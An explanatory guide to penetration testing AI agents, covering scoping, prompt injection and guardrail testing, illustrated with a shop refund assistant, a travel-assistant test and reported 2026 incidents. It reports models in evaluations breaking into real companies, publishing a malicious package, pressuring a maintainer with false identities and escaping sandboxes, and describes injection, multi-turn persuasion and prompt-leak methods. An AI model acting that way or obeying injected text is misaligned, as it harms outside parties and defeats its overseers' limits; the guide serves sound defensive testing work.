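# Penetration testing of AI agents in four stages: prompts, tools, data, and APIs and costs

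## What an agent penetration test covers and how its four stages divide the work

An AI agent is a language model that plans, calls tools and reads the results in a loop until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search internal documents and move money. A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope, to break a system's security and prove the damage that could follow. Testers did this to networks and websites long before language models existed. An agent gives them more to attack, because text that almost anyone can write, such as an email or a support ticket, may steer software that holds passwords and spends money.

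The work divides into four stages: prompts and guardrails, tools and code execution, stored data and retrieval, and APIs and costs. A guardrail is a filter or instruction meant to stop unwanted input, output or action. An API (application programming interface) is the entry point one program uses to call another. The work is split this way because of how an agent handles a request.

### One request through a refund assistant

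In this invented example, a shop's refund assistant chats with customers on the shop's website. It has four tools: order lookup, refund, email, and a small environment for running code, which it uses to work out partial refunds. Its knowledge base holds the returns policy, product manuals and old customer tickets. It also has memory, which is text an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. The shop's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, allow refunds of up to £100 on the customer's own orders. Larger refunds go to a member of staff.

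A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reviews research on the attack surface of agents and sets out a general design for them. In that design, the customer's request crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

1. User input. The customer's message joins the system prompt in the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces anything. This is the first trust boundary, since a stranger's words now sit beside the shop's own.
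2. Plan. The model breaks the goal into steps: find the order, check the policy, pay, confirm by email. No new data enters here, but everything already in the context can shape the plan.
3. Retrieval. Software turns the request into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, finds the stored passages whose numbers lie closest, and adds those passages to the context. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: fetching stored documents that match a query and adding them to the model's input. The passages cross a second boundary. One may come from the shop's lawyers, another from a ticket that some other customer wrote last year.
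4. Tool call. The model writes a structured request (refund, this order, this amount) and ordinary software carries it out. Text has become an action, which makes this the third boundary. There is a fourth just behind it, where the refund tool contacts the payment company with the shop's own credentials.
5. Result. The tool's answer goes back into the context, across a fifth boundary. An order record looks like the shop's own data, yet it may contain a delivery note that the customer typed at the checkout.
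6. Memory. The assistant saves a note, perhaps that this customer prefers refunds to a card. The sixth boundary runs between this session and every later one that reads the note.

Planning, retrieval, tool calls and results repeat until the assistant reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw a strict boundary around the parts whose failure would undermine the whole system: the model's weights and system prompt, the software that runs and confines the tools, the store of secrets, and the indexing pipeline and stores behind private document collections. User input, outside content and tool outputs stay outside. The model's own output is in effect outside too, since they describe the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything executes it. The refund assistant doesn't fully fit this scheme, because its knowledge base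 is a private store, which belongs inside the boundary, but customers write part of it.

### Why the model cannot reliably sort instructions from data

These boundaries matter more because the model can't reliably tell which parts of its context are instructions and which are only material to read. The system prompt, the customer's message, the old tickets and the tool results reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from the sequence so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the model has no underlying distinction between instructions and data. Developers can label retrieved text as data, and model makers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, but in his account these measures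 add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it.

Attackers exploit this in two ways. In direct prompt injection, a user types text to make the model disregard its instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, web page or tool output, and never needs to talk to the agent. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

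Older systems had the same weakness and got rid of it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone switches once took control signals over the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle down the line could work as a command. In the 1980s, a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries prevent this by defining in advance which part of a query is the command, so the database engine never interprets a user's entry as one. A language model has no separate channel for commands, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection can be. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone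 with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

Microsoft's AI red team is more hopeful. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) expect layered defences to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, an old flaw in which overlong input turns into commands. Buffer overflows still occur, but much less freely than before. The two sources give similar advice on how to design a system today. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and David C measures the possible harm of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A tester who accepts this advice expects some wording to get past the model eventually, so they check both whether the model resists and what an attacker gains when it doesn't.

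### What makes it a penetration test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines penetration testing in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) as imitating real attacks to find ways around the protections of a program, computer system or network. Most such tests involve looking for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. The guide distinguishes penetration testing, in which the tester exploits a flaw to confirm it, from vulnerability scanning, which only reports that a flaw may exist. Penetration tests are not exhaustive. The text of the US federal control on penetration testing, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, lists time, resources and skills among the constraints.

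Testers have to confirm findings carefully because a model can report actions it never took. If the refund assistant replies that it has paid out £5,000, a matching entry in a test payment account would confirm the finding. Much of the proof comes from the trace, the full record of a run's inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, results and costs. To detect leaks, testers plant a canary, a harmless marked record or credential whose appearance in the wrong place proves that data got out.

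The same attack may also work on one run and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat it and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. *AI security testing*, guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also recommends reporting observed rates rather than a single pass or fail. An attack with a low success rate may still be a risk, because an attacker who can open a new chat at no cost can try again.

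Red teaming overlaps with penetration testing. NIST's glossary defines a red team as an authorised group that emulates an adversary against a whole enterprise to show what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders. According to the federal control text that ATO Pathways reproduces, red team exercises extend the aims of penetration testing by examining how well an organisation can defend itself, and they may include contacting staff by email or telephone. A penetration test of the refund assistant checks whether an outsider can get money out of it. A red team exercise would also check whether anyone at the shop notices, and the team might ring the support desk to talk a member of staff into approving the payment.

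Penetration testing and red teaming overlap. NIST itself says a penetration test can help determine defenders' ability to detect an attack. AI companies use "red teaming" even more broadly. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, include harmful output that an ordinary user encounters by accident. Much published work on agents is called "red teaming" but also fits NIST's definition of a penetration test, so the label does not reliably show what the testers did.

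A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets people compare many models on equal terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms already defined, while hands-on testing takes far more human effort but can find new harms that depend on the setting. No public dataset contains the refund assistant's £100 limit or the fact that it reads old tickets. A fixed set also leaves out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defence responded. Penetration testers routinely work this way, and NIST's diagram of the process loops from each attack back to further discovery.

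### The four stages

| Stage | What the tester attacks | Question | Evidence that proves a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts and guardrails | The model's instructions and the filters around it, through user messages and through content the agent reads | Can text turn the model? | A trace in which the model breaks its instructions, for example by requesting a forbidden refund, with the success rate over repeated runs |
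| 2. Tools and code execution | The tools, the values they accept, their permissions, and the environment that runs code | What can the agent then do? | A change outside the model: money in a test account, an email in the tester's inbox, a file written where the code tool has no business writing |
| 3. Stored data and retrieval | The knowledge base, its index and the agent's memory | Can an attacker plant stored data, or make it leak? | A planted passage in the retrieval record together with the answer or action it changed; a canary from one customer's records in another customer's session |
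| 4. APIs and costs | The interfaces around the agent, the credentials it holds, its rate limits and its bill | Do the interfaces and the budget hold? | Data or an action from an interface that should have refused the caller; metered spending above the agreed cap |

In the lower half of the table, "poisoning" means planting content in a document store or memory so that it changes later answers or actions, and "unbounded consumption" is OWASP's name for use of a model without limits, which causes outages or large bills.

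Testers file each finding under the stage whose question it answers, whatever route the attack took. Suppose someone opens a ticket about a faulty kettle and hides in it an instruction to pay double. Weeks later another customer complains about the same kettle, and the assistant retrieves the ticket, follows the instruction and pays £180. The stage one finding is that the model followed an instruction in a ticket. The stage two finding is that the refund tool paid more than £100 without staff approval. The stage three finding is that a stranger's ticket could enter the knowledge base unchecked and change a later refund. If the tester can also bypass the assistant, call the refund interface directly and get paid again, that is a stage four finding. These failures need different repairs, since screening tickets would not make the refund tool enforce its limit.

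Some cases fall near the boundary between stages. An instruction in an email that the agent reads once, during the task, belongs to stage one. If the same instruction is in a store that the agent will search again next month, it also belongs to stage three. An attacker who makes the agent misuse its refund tool is working in stage two, while one who bypasses the agent and goes directly to the payment interface is working in stage four. A single order lookup is harmless, but ten thousand in an hour are a stage four problem, even if each one is permitted.

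A tester can start a stage without having succeeded at the previous one. OWASP recommends bypassing the model to send crafted tool calls straight to the layer that controls access, and querying the document index directly under different users' credentials. If the index returns another customer's ticket, it has failed the test, even if the model then refuses to repeat the ticket's contents. Testing the refund assistant's tools separately matters because a model that resists every test prompt can hide the fact that the refund tool has no working limit. That flaw becomes exploitable when the shop changes models or someone finds a more effective prompt.

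Attackers can exploit some flaws without using the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing AI application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could upload a specially made file that made the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders could not reach. A test made up only of prompts would have missed this flaw, which the owners fixed by updating the library and isolating the component.

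### Where the division comes from

The four stages are a selection from a longer list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an agent's entry points into eight surfaces, and list what an attacker typically needs for each and where the effect persists. The last column of the table below adds the stage that covers each surface.

| Surface | What the attacker needs | Where the effect persists | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
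| Prompts and content | A way to type to the agent, or to write something it reads | The session | 1 |
| Retrieval: indexing | A way to change the document collection | The index | 3 |
| Retrieval: querying | Unvetted sources or weak access control | Not applicable | 3 |
| Tools | A tool with loose rules on what it accepts | The workspace | 2 |
| APIs and cloud services | Access tokens with overly broad rights | The token | 4 |
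| State and memory | Memory the attacker can write to | The memory | 3 |
| Several agents together | An open message channel, weak authentication | The network of agents | None |
| Supply chain | Trust in a plugin or software dependency | The update channel | None |

The persistence column is a fair argument for giving stored data its own stage. By that column's account, an injected prompt lasts as long as the session, while a poisoned document stays in the index and can affect people who were not there when it was added. The paper lists cost abuse under tools and billing under APIs, but here stage four covers both because the same spending cap should stop both.

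In its advice on defences, the paper also recommends that organisations include agents in penetration tests. The tests should cover direct and indirect prompt injection, abuse of tools, poisoning of retrieved documents, and misuse of connectors, which link an agent to outside services. Testers should also check the hardening of internal APIs, storage and identity. This list is close to the four stages, although the paper does not number the items or put them in order.

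The paper is a review that also proposes metrics. It draws on 14 peer-reviewed papers, five preprints, three standards and industry documents and a handful of technical blogs, dated 2023 to 2025. These were selected from about 100 candidates, of which about 40 were read in full. The sources reasonably support the claim that each surface exists and that people have attacked it, but they are not evidence that testers who divide their work into these four stages find more flaws than testers who divide it differently.

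The four stages are a working division rather than a standard, and other guides divide the work differently. OWASP scopes penetration tests of agents by four layers (the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents) and has a separate five-part scheme for retrieval. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and analysis of behaviour at run time. NIST splits a test by time into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and notes in a footnote to its guide that there are many acceptable ways to group the work. Each of the four agent stages can go through all of NIST's phases, so the two schemes can be used together.

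The refund assistant works alone, so omitting the row on several agents matters little here. The supply chain is a more serious omission because the assistant's model, its code environment and the library that reads its product manuals may all come from third parties.

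## Setting up the test: scope, permissions and the 2026 test runs that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their makers, had built the test environments. Over the next seven weeks OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed similar events in tests run with Irregular. AI companies run such tests before release to measure a model's hacking ability and decide what safeguards it needs. The model was the attacker in these tests, whereas it is the target in a penetration test of an agent. But the problems began with how people had set up the environment, and a penetration test of an agent can go wrong in the same way.

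### The faults and their consequences

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompt also didn't limit where the models could look.

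Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model got into an outside organisation. In four of them, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the sixth run, an internal research model compromised one company's application. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

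OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website, again because of a matching name and an internet connection that should have been off. Meta confirmed its own case the next day. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Muse Spark 1.1 breached an unnamed outside service. Google's case was the last to become public, on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

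Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one issue in a single scenario. Irregular's engineers had checked whether the fictional company's name was already in use, but missed a little-known real domain. This explains only part of what Anthropic found, since its three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three had an open internet connection, so a better name check would not have been enough.

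The incidents were also rare. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, so someone who read a sample of the logs would probably have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, found in transcripts that the company's large first review had overlooked. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

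Other companies' tests failed in different ways that summer. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) attributes an incident at Moonshot AI to an overly permissive allowlist, the list of outside addresses a system may contact. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a constrained environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

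### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written terms of a test, covering what the testers may attack, how, and when they must stop. According to SC Media's October 2026 commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, security teams normally use them to name the targets, excluded systems and credentials, set stop conditions, require notice if the tester encounters production data, and specify how long to keep the evidence. These terms rely on the environment behaving as both parties expect, which it did not in Irregular's tests. The rules for testing an agent therefore need to cover the environment as well as the attacks.

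The tester works on a copy of the system that contains synthetic data, such as invented customers, orders and documents, so that a successful attack doesn't put real people's records in the tester's logs. The synthetic data should still resemble the real data in form and quantity, because an agent may behave differently when searching ten thousand messy documents than when searching ten tidy ones.

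The copy should be able to reach only an agreed list of addresses on the live internet. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck recommends denying outgoing traffic by default and logging every connection the agent attempts. The Moonshot case is a reason to keep the list short. Before the first attack, the tester tries to reach an unlisted address from inside the copy and confirms that the attempt fails. Anthropic concedes that careful validation of this kind would have helped expose the problem sooner. Irregular now wants to recheck fictional names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Names ending in .example or .test avoid this problem because internet standards reserve them, but they look less realistic.

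Every password and key in the copy should be a dummy that doesn't work outside it. Testers put a different canary in each data store so that they can tell where a leaked record came from. Test keys for a paid model need a spending cap. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit.

Stop conditions should work whatever the model does. In Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then went back to concluding that it was in a simulation. The internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Three incidents are too few to rank the models, as Anthropic says, but they show that a test can't depend on the model to end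 it. Software should halt the run when the agent contacts an address that is not on the list, when a canary appears in outgoing traffic, or when spending reaches the cap. A person should halt it if they find real customer data. The rules also name someone on each side who can stop the test at any hour and who will tell any outsider affected.

When an agent exceeds its limits during a test, the record should show whether it obeyed the tester's planted instruction or went too far unprompted. The two kinds of failure may need different repairs, even if the damage looks the same. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary practices that three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published on 16 October 2026. The agencies use the term "control incident" for a significant action by a highly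 capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary.

At the end, the testers remove everything they planted, including documents, memory entries, accounts and files, because anything left behind can cause trouble later. OpenAI reports that one of its models, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed in public. The surest method is to delete the whole copy after saving the traces. Anthropic found its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

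The commentary in SC Media also proposes a term giving clients the right to ask the testing firm, months later, whether a newly discovered configuration fault affected their test. To answer, the firm needs a record of which version ran, with what settings, and who approved them. The summer's events make this a reasonable request. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had told all four AI companies in late July, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

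### The inventory

Nobody can agree on a scope without knowing what the agent consists of, so the owner and the tester first draw up an inventory.

| Item | What to record | Why the tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Provider, version and settings of every model, including small ones that filter or route requests | A new version can change the results |
| Prompts | The system prompt, tool descriptions and any text wrapped around retrieved documents | They state the rules that an attack tries to break |
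| Tools | Each action, the values it accepts, and whether anyone can undo it | They set the worst possible outcome |
| Identities | The accounts, keys and tokens the agent uses, and the roles of its users | They show whose rights an attacker would gain |
| Data sources | Document stores, memory, mailboxes and websites, with who can write to each | Anything a stranger can write to is a way in |
| Endpoints | Every address at which a program can call the agent, its tools or its stores | An attacker may go around the model |

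Owners tend to list what they meant to build, so a simple check is to run some ordinary requests through the copy and compare the traces and network logs with the inventory. Any tool, account or address missing from the inventory needs an explanation before testing starts. The comparison can also reveal an internet connection that everyone believed was off.

### How much the tester knows

Testers can start with no inside knowledge, some, or all of it. Security people call these black-box, grey-box and white-box tests.

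A tester given no knowledge of the system starts with what a stranger has, perhaps a chat window and a web address. This gives the best idea of how much work an outsider would need to do. But discovery takes up much of the available time, and the tester may never find a tool that the agent calls only in unusual cases. If such a test finds nothing, that is little evidence that the parts the tester never reached are secure.

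A tester with partial knowledge usually has ordinary user accounts, a list of tools and a description of the data sources. With two customer accounts, the tester can test whether one customer's data reaches the other, which is hard to do from a single chat window. The tester still can't read the code, so they may not notice that the developers left a check out of a rarely used function.

In a full-knowledge test, the tester also gets the system prompt, source code, architecture documents and logs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends this in *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation*, on the grounds that generic scanners miss flaws in how an agent builds its tool calls or hands work to other agents. The page also promotes an AWS product that does such testing, and it gives no figures comparing tests with and without the documents. The reasoning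 is still sound, because a tester who can see that a tool never checks an amount doesn't have to find out by guessing. AWS also says that people have to add scenarios to the automated tests for injection across several agents, poisoned memory and ways around human approval. A full-knowledge test can't show how likely an outsider is to discover the same flaws, but testers can partly make up for this by repeating their most serious findings from an ordinary customer account.

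### Permissions and consent

The agent's test account needs the same permissions as its production account. If the refund assistant's test account can't make payments, an attack that would take money from the real shop fails in the test, and the owner is falsely reassured. Testing with an administrator's account produces findings that no attacker could reproduce in production. The test copy should therefore have exactly the same roles, limits and approval steps as the real system, but the accounts it can reach should hold no real money or data.

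The guardrails should also match production. Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the filters it puts on released models because it wanted to measure what the model could do, and it says those filters would have blocked the behaviour. A product test should cover what the customer relies on, including the filters, so they stay on for the main test. If the testers also want runs with the filters off, the rules of engagement should allow for them.

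An agent's owner can authorise attacks only on what it owns, such as its prompts, filters, tool code and data. Most companies rent their model from a provider and connect it to other companies' payment, email or storage services. The owner can't authorise attacks on the model provider's servers or these outside services, where other customers' data may be at risk, so the tester reads each provider's terms on security testing and asks for written permission if the terms leave doubt. Even permitted attack prompts may look like abuse to the model provider, which could block them or suspend the account during the test.

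Consent also requires a shared understanding of the setup. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that they had different expectations for how evaluations that normally use the internet would run. OpenAI has since said it will review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects for isolation, credentials, monitoring and escalation.

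### Realism against isolation

Testing without internet access is safer but less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it loses much of its value. AISI deliberately allowed access in July 2026 so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Eurasia Review reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm.

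Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's experience suggests that wording alone is a weak control, although its prompt did leave a gap. AISI paused its highest-risk tests afterwards. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI can resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

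The usual compromise is to simulate the outside world. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has built an "offline world" of saved web pages for them to browse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A product test can similarly use a mock payment service that logs each payment, a mail server that delivers only to the tester, and saved web pages in which the tester can hide instructions.

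Irregular's argument for live access is weaker for product tests than for tests of hacking ability. In a hacking test, the model plays the attacker, so cutting its connection removes tools an attacker would have. In a product test, a human plays the attacker and can do research on a separate machine, while the agent needs only the pages and services it would encounter in normal use. The argument is somewhat stronger when testers use AI agents to carry out the attacks, as AWS proposes, but those agents then need the same containment as the models in the summer's incidents.

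Isolation can fail too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes setting the company's strongest models to attack its own sealed environment, and Engadget reports that some escaped the virtual machines meant to hold them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now also monitors the models instead of relying on sandboxing alone. Simulated services are limited because they behave only as their builders expect. A mock payment service won't reproduce the real one's fraud checks or its odd responses to malformed requests. If a finding depends on such details, the tester can repeat it on the payment company's own test system, with that company's permission.

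## Testing prompts and guardrails: Milliman's test of its own assistant

Once the scope, test copy and inventory are agreed, the tester can begin the first stage, which checks whether text can make the model misbehave. Milliman's *Securing AI agents*, published on 13 August 2026, describes such a test. Milliman, a consulting firm, built an assistant that books holidays in Cornwall, in south-west England. DeepKeep, an Israeli company that tests and protects AI systems, then attacked it. The paper is more useful as a demonstration of the risks than as a measurement of them, because Milliman built the assistant to show those risks and DeepKeep sells the kind of protection the paper recommends.

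### The Cornwall travel assistant

A customer's message first goes through a guardrail, a set of instructions defining what the assistant may discuss. If the message passes, a supervisor splits the request into tasks, sends each one to a tool such as a weather service or the hotel database, and combines the results into an answer. Other instructions tell the model how to use its tools, but the guardrail is the only filter, and it checks only the customer's message.

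The guardrail checks the topic of a message, not its purpose. In Milliman's example, the assistant refused to give a recipe for beef stew when asked directly, but wrote it out in full when the same request was part of a coding task about hotel bookings.

DeepKeep's testers used the assistant's public endpoint and had no access to its code, so this was a black-box test. An automated agent ran attacks at scale, while researchers handled the harder conversations by hand. The testers tried to get the assistant to go outside its Cornwall scope, break its own rules, and reveal internal information. Milliman sorts the nine findings by OWASP's 2026 top ten risks for agent applications. The last column of the table adds the stage whose question each finding mainly answers.

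| What happened | OWASP category | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| A polite follow-up question got the assistant to reveal its database query and internal API calls | Exploiting trust between people and agents | 1 |
| A factual exchange about overtourism turned into an invented horror story | Rogue agents | 1 |
| The assistant gave out a supposed third party's booking details without checking who was asking | Memory and context poisoning | 3 |
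| One very broad request set off repeated tool calls until an outside service hit its rate limit | Tool misuse | 4 |
| The booking agent inserted fake records and added a column to the hotels table | Tool misuse | 2 |
| The assistant wrote computer code on demand, including scripts to push users toward booking links | Unexpected code execution | 1 |
| An ordinary booking conversation gradually led to a change in the database structure | Tool misuse | 2 |
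| The assistant refused an off-topic weather request, then allowed it once the user tied it to travel | Tool misuse | 1 |
| A fake system instruction and a story of hardship won a promise of a free night | Goal hijack; exploiting trust | 1 |

The findings fall under six of OWASP's ten categories. This matches the body of the paper, which says the assistant was vulnerable across more than half of the list, but the summary says "virtually the entire" list. No findings fall under the other four categories, which cover stolen privileges, the supply chain, messages between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to another. Testers with only a public endpoint would have had trouble examining most of these.

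Milliman doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often they succeeded, so readers can't tell how hard the assistant was to break. Some findings also need better proof. The assistant said it had added a free night, but the paper shows no changed booking. Milliman calls the third party "supposed", so the assistant may have leaked a real record or made one up. A canary in the bookings table would have shown which.

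Milliman concludes that one filter is not enough. Its best argument is an attack outside the nine findings, in which a hotel owner adds a false official notice to their own database entry and the assistant later tells another customer that the competing hotels have lost their licences. Even a perfect filter on customer messages would miss this attack, because the customer's question is innocent. The paper therefore recommends checks on the input, around tool calls, and on the output, along with continuous monitoring. It reports no test of an assistant with all four, so the evidence that one topic filter fails is much stronger than the evidence that the layered design works.

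### Working through the stage

A tester with more access than DeepKeep had can follow a fuller procedure. For the shop's refund assistant, the tester first lists every channel that carries text to the model. The inventory already records most of these channels and who can write to each, but it may omit less obvious ones, such as the text in an uploaded photo of a broken lamp. The tester then notes whether a guardrail checks each channel. For Milliman's assistant, this list would have shown that hotel records reached the model unchecked.

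The tester then records normal behaviour by running ordinary requests several times each and saving the traces. These should include awkward but honest requests, such as an angry customer demanding a manager, someone quoting a scam email they received, or someone writing in Polish. The traces show how often the assistant completes its work and how often the guardrail blocks harmless requests. Language models also make things up when nobody is attacking them, so without this record nobody can tell whether DeepKeep's persuasion caused the horror story about overtourism.

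The attacks come next, each with a goal that the trace can confirm, such as a requested refund above £100.

Direct injection comes from the customer. The message may imitate an instruction from the shop, present a forbidden request as part of a permitted one, or appeal to sympathy. DeepKeep got its free night by combining a fake instruction with a hardship story. The tester tries these methods separately as well as together, because a combined success doesn't show which part worked.

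Multi-turn persuasion spreads the attack over a conversation. Each message looks harmless, and the assistant's earlier concessions become part of the context for the next request. This works particularly well against a guardrail that checks one message at a time. DeepKeep's database change happened this way. A test that sends only single messages will miss this kind of attack.

To test altered encodings, the tester disguises a request without changing its meaning, using other languages, misspellings, character codes or text inside images. A guardrail is often a much smaller model than the one it protects, so it may fail to recognise text that the larger model can interpret. The strongest current models resist most well-known disguises, but a small guardrail in front of them may not.

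For indirect injection, the tester plants instructions only in channels that an outsider could write to. The tester may add a delivery note, for example, but may not edit the shop's returns policy unless an outsider could do that too. The tester starts with a harmless goal, such as making the assistant add an unusual word to its reply, to find out which channels can carry instructions that the assistant follows. A refusal is a good result when a customer asks for something forbidden, but it isn't enough when a stranger has hidden an instruction in the customer's order record, because the customer still deserves an answer. The tester therefore scores both whether the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction and whether it finished the customer's task.

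The tester also checks whether hidden instructions leak. A canary phrase in the system prompt makes exact copies easy to find, but the tester has to read the responses to catch translations and paraphrases, and compare any apparent leak with the real text because models can produce convincing fakes. Owners should expect these instructions to get out eventually. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, someone known as Pliny has published the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which runs to about 950,000 characters. The seriousness of a leak depends on what it contains. An attacker gains little from learning the £100 refund limit if the refund tool enforces it, but a password in the prompt would be a serious finding by itself.

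Finally, the tester runs a labelled set of attacks and harmless messages through the guardrail alone and counts its mistakes, then tests the whole system. The whole-system test is needed to find out what damage the attacks can do, since some that get past the guardrail will fail against the model. Used alone, however, it can hide a guardrail that does nothing, because a resistant model makes the guardrail look effective. The tester then repeats both tests with adaptive attacks, which often change the results completely.

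### A guardrail's two error rates

Milliman also tested DeepKeep's firewall on the Cornwall assistant, applying it only to user input. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and mistakenly blocked 4% of legitimate requests.

The catch rate and the false alarm rate are only useful together, because a guardrail could catch every attack by blocking every message, or avoid all false alarms by blocking none. Most guardrails give each message a score and block those above a threshold, so the owner can always raise the catch rate by accepting more false alarms.

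False alarms matter more than they seem to because attacks are rare. Suppose the refund assistant gets 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are attacks. The guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages.

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless messages flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- All alerts: about 109
- Share of alerts that are real attacks: 9.5 ÷ 109.4, or about 9%

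If the guardrail sends its alerts to staff, they read about 109 messages a day to find nine or ten attacks. If it blocks automatically, the shop turns away about 100 honest customers a day. With the figures for DeepKeep's firewall, the same traffic would produce 9.4 real alerts and about 400 false ones, so only about 2% of the alerts would be real. The criteria agreed for that test allowed any false-alarm rate below 10%, which could mean nearly 1,000 wrongly blocked messages a day.

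The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the proportion of attacks in the test set. If half of the 10,000 messages were attacks, the same guardrail would be right in 99% of its alerts. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99%, and the shop would still see 9%. The two error rates don't depend on that proportion, though they do depend on which attacks and harmless messages the test contains. Milliman doesn't give the size or contents of the test set it used for the firewall.

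The problem is worse for an agent because it reads many texts for one task. If the refund assistant's guardrail checks 20 documents per task and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks, assuming its mistakes are independent.

Anthropic has faced the same trade-off with the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests to its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin and that the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before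 needs to be measured separately.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A catch rate also describes only the attacks in the test, and it can be a poor guide to how a defence will hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested twelve published defences, attacking each with a method chosen to suit it. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

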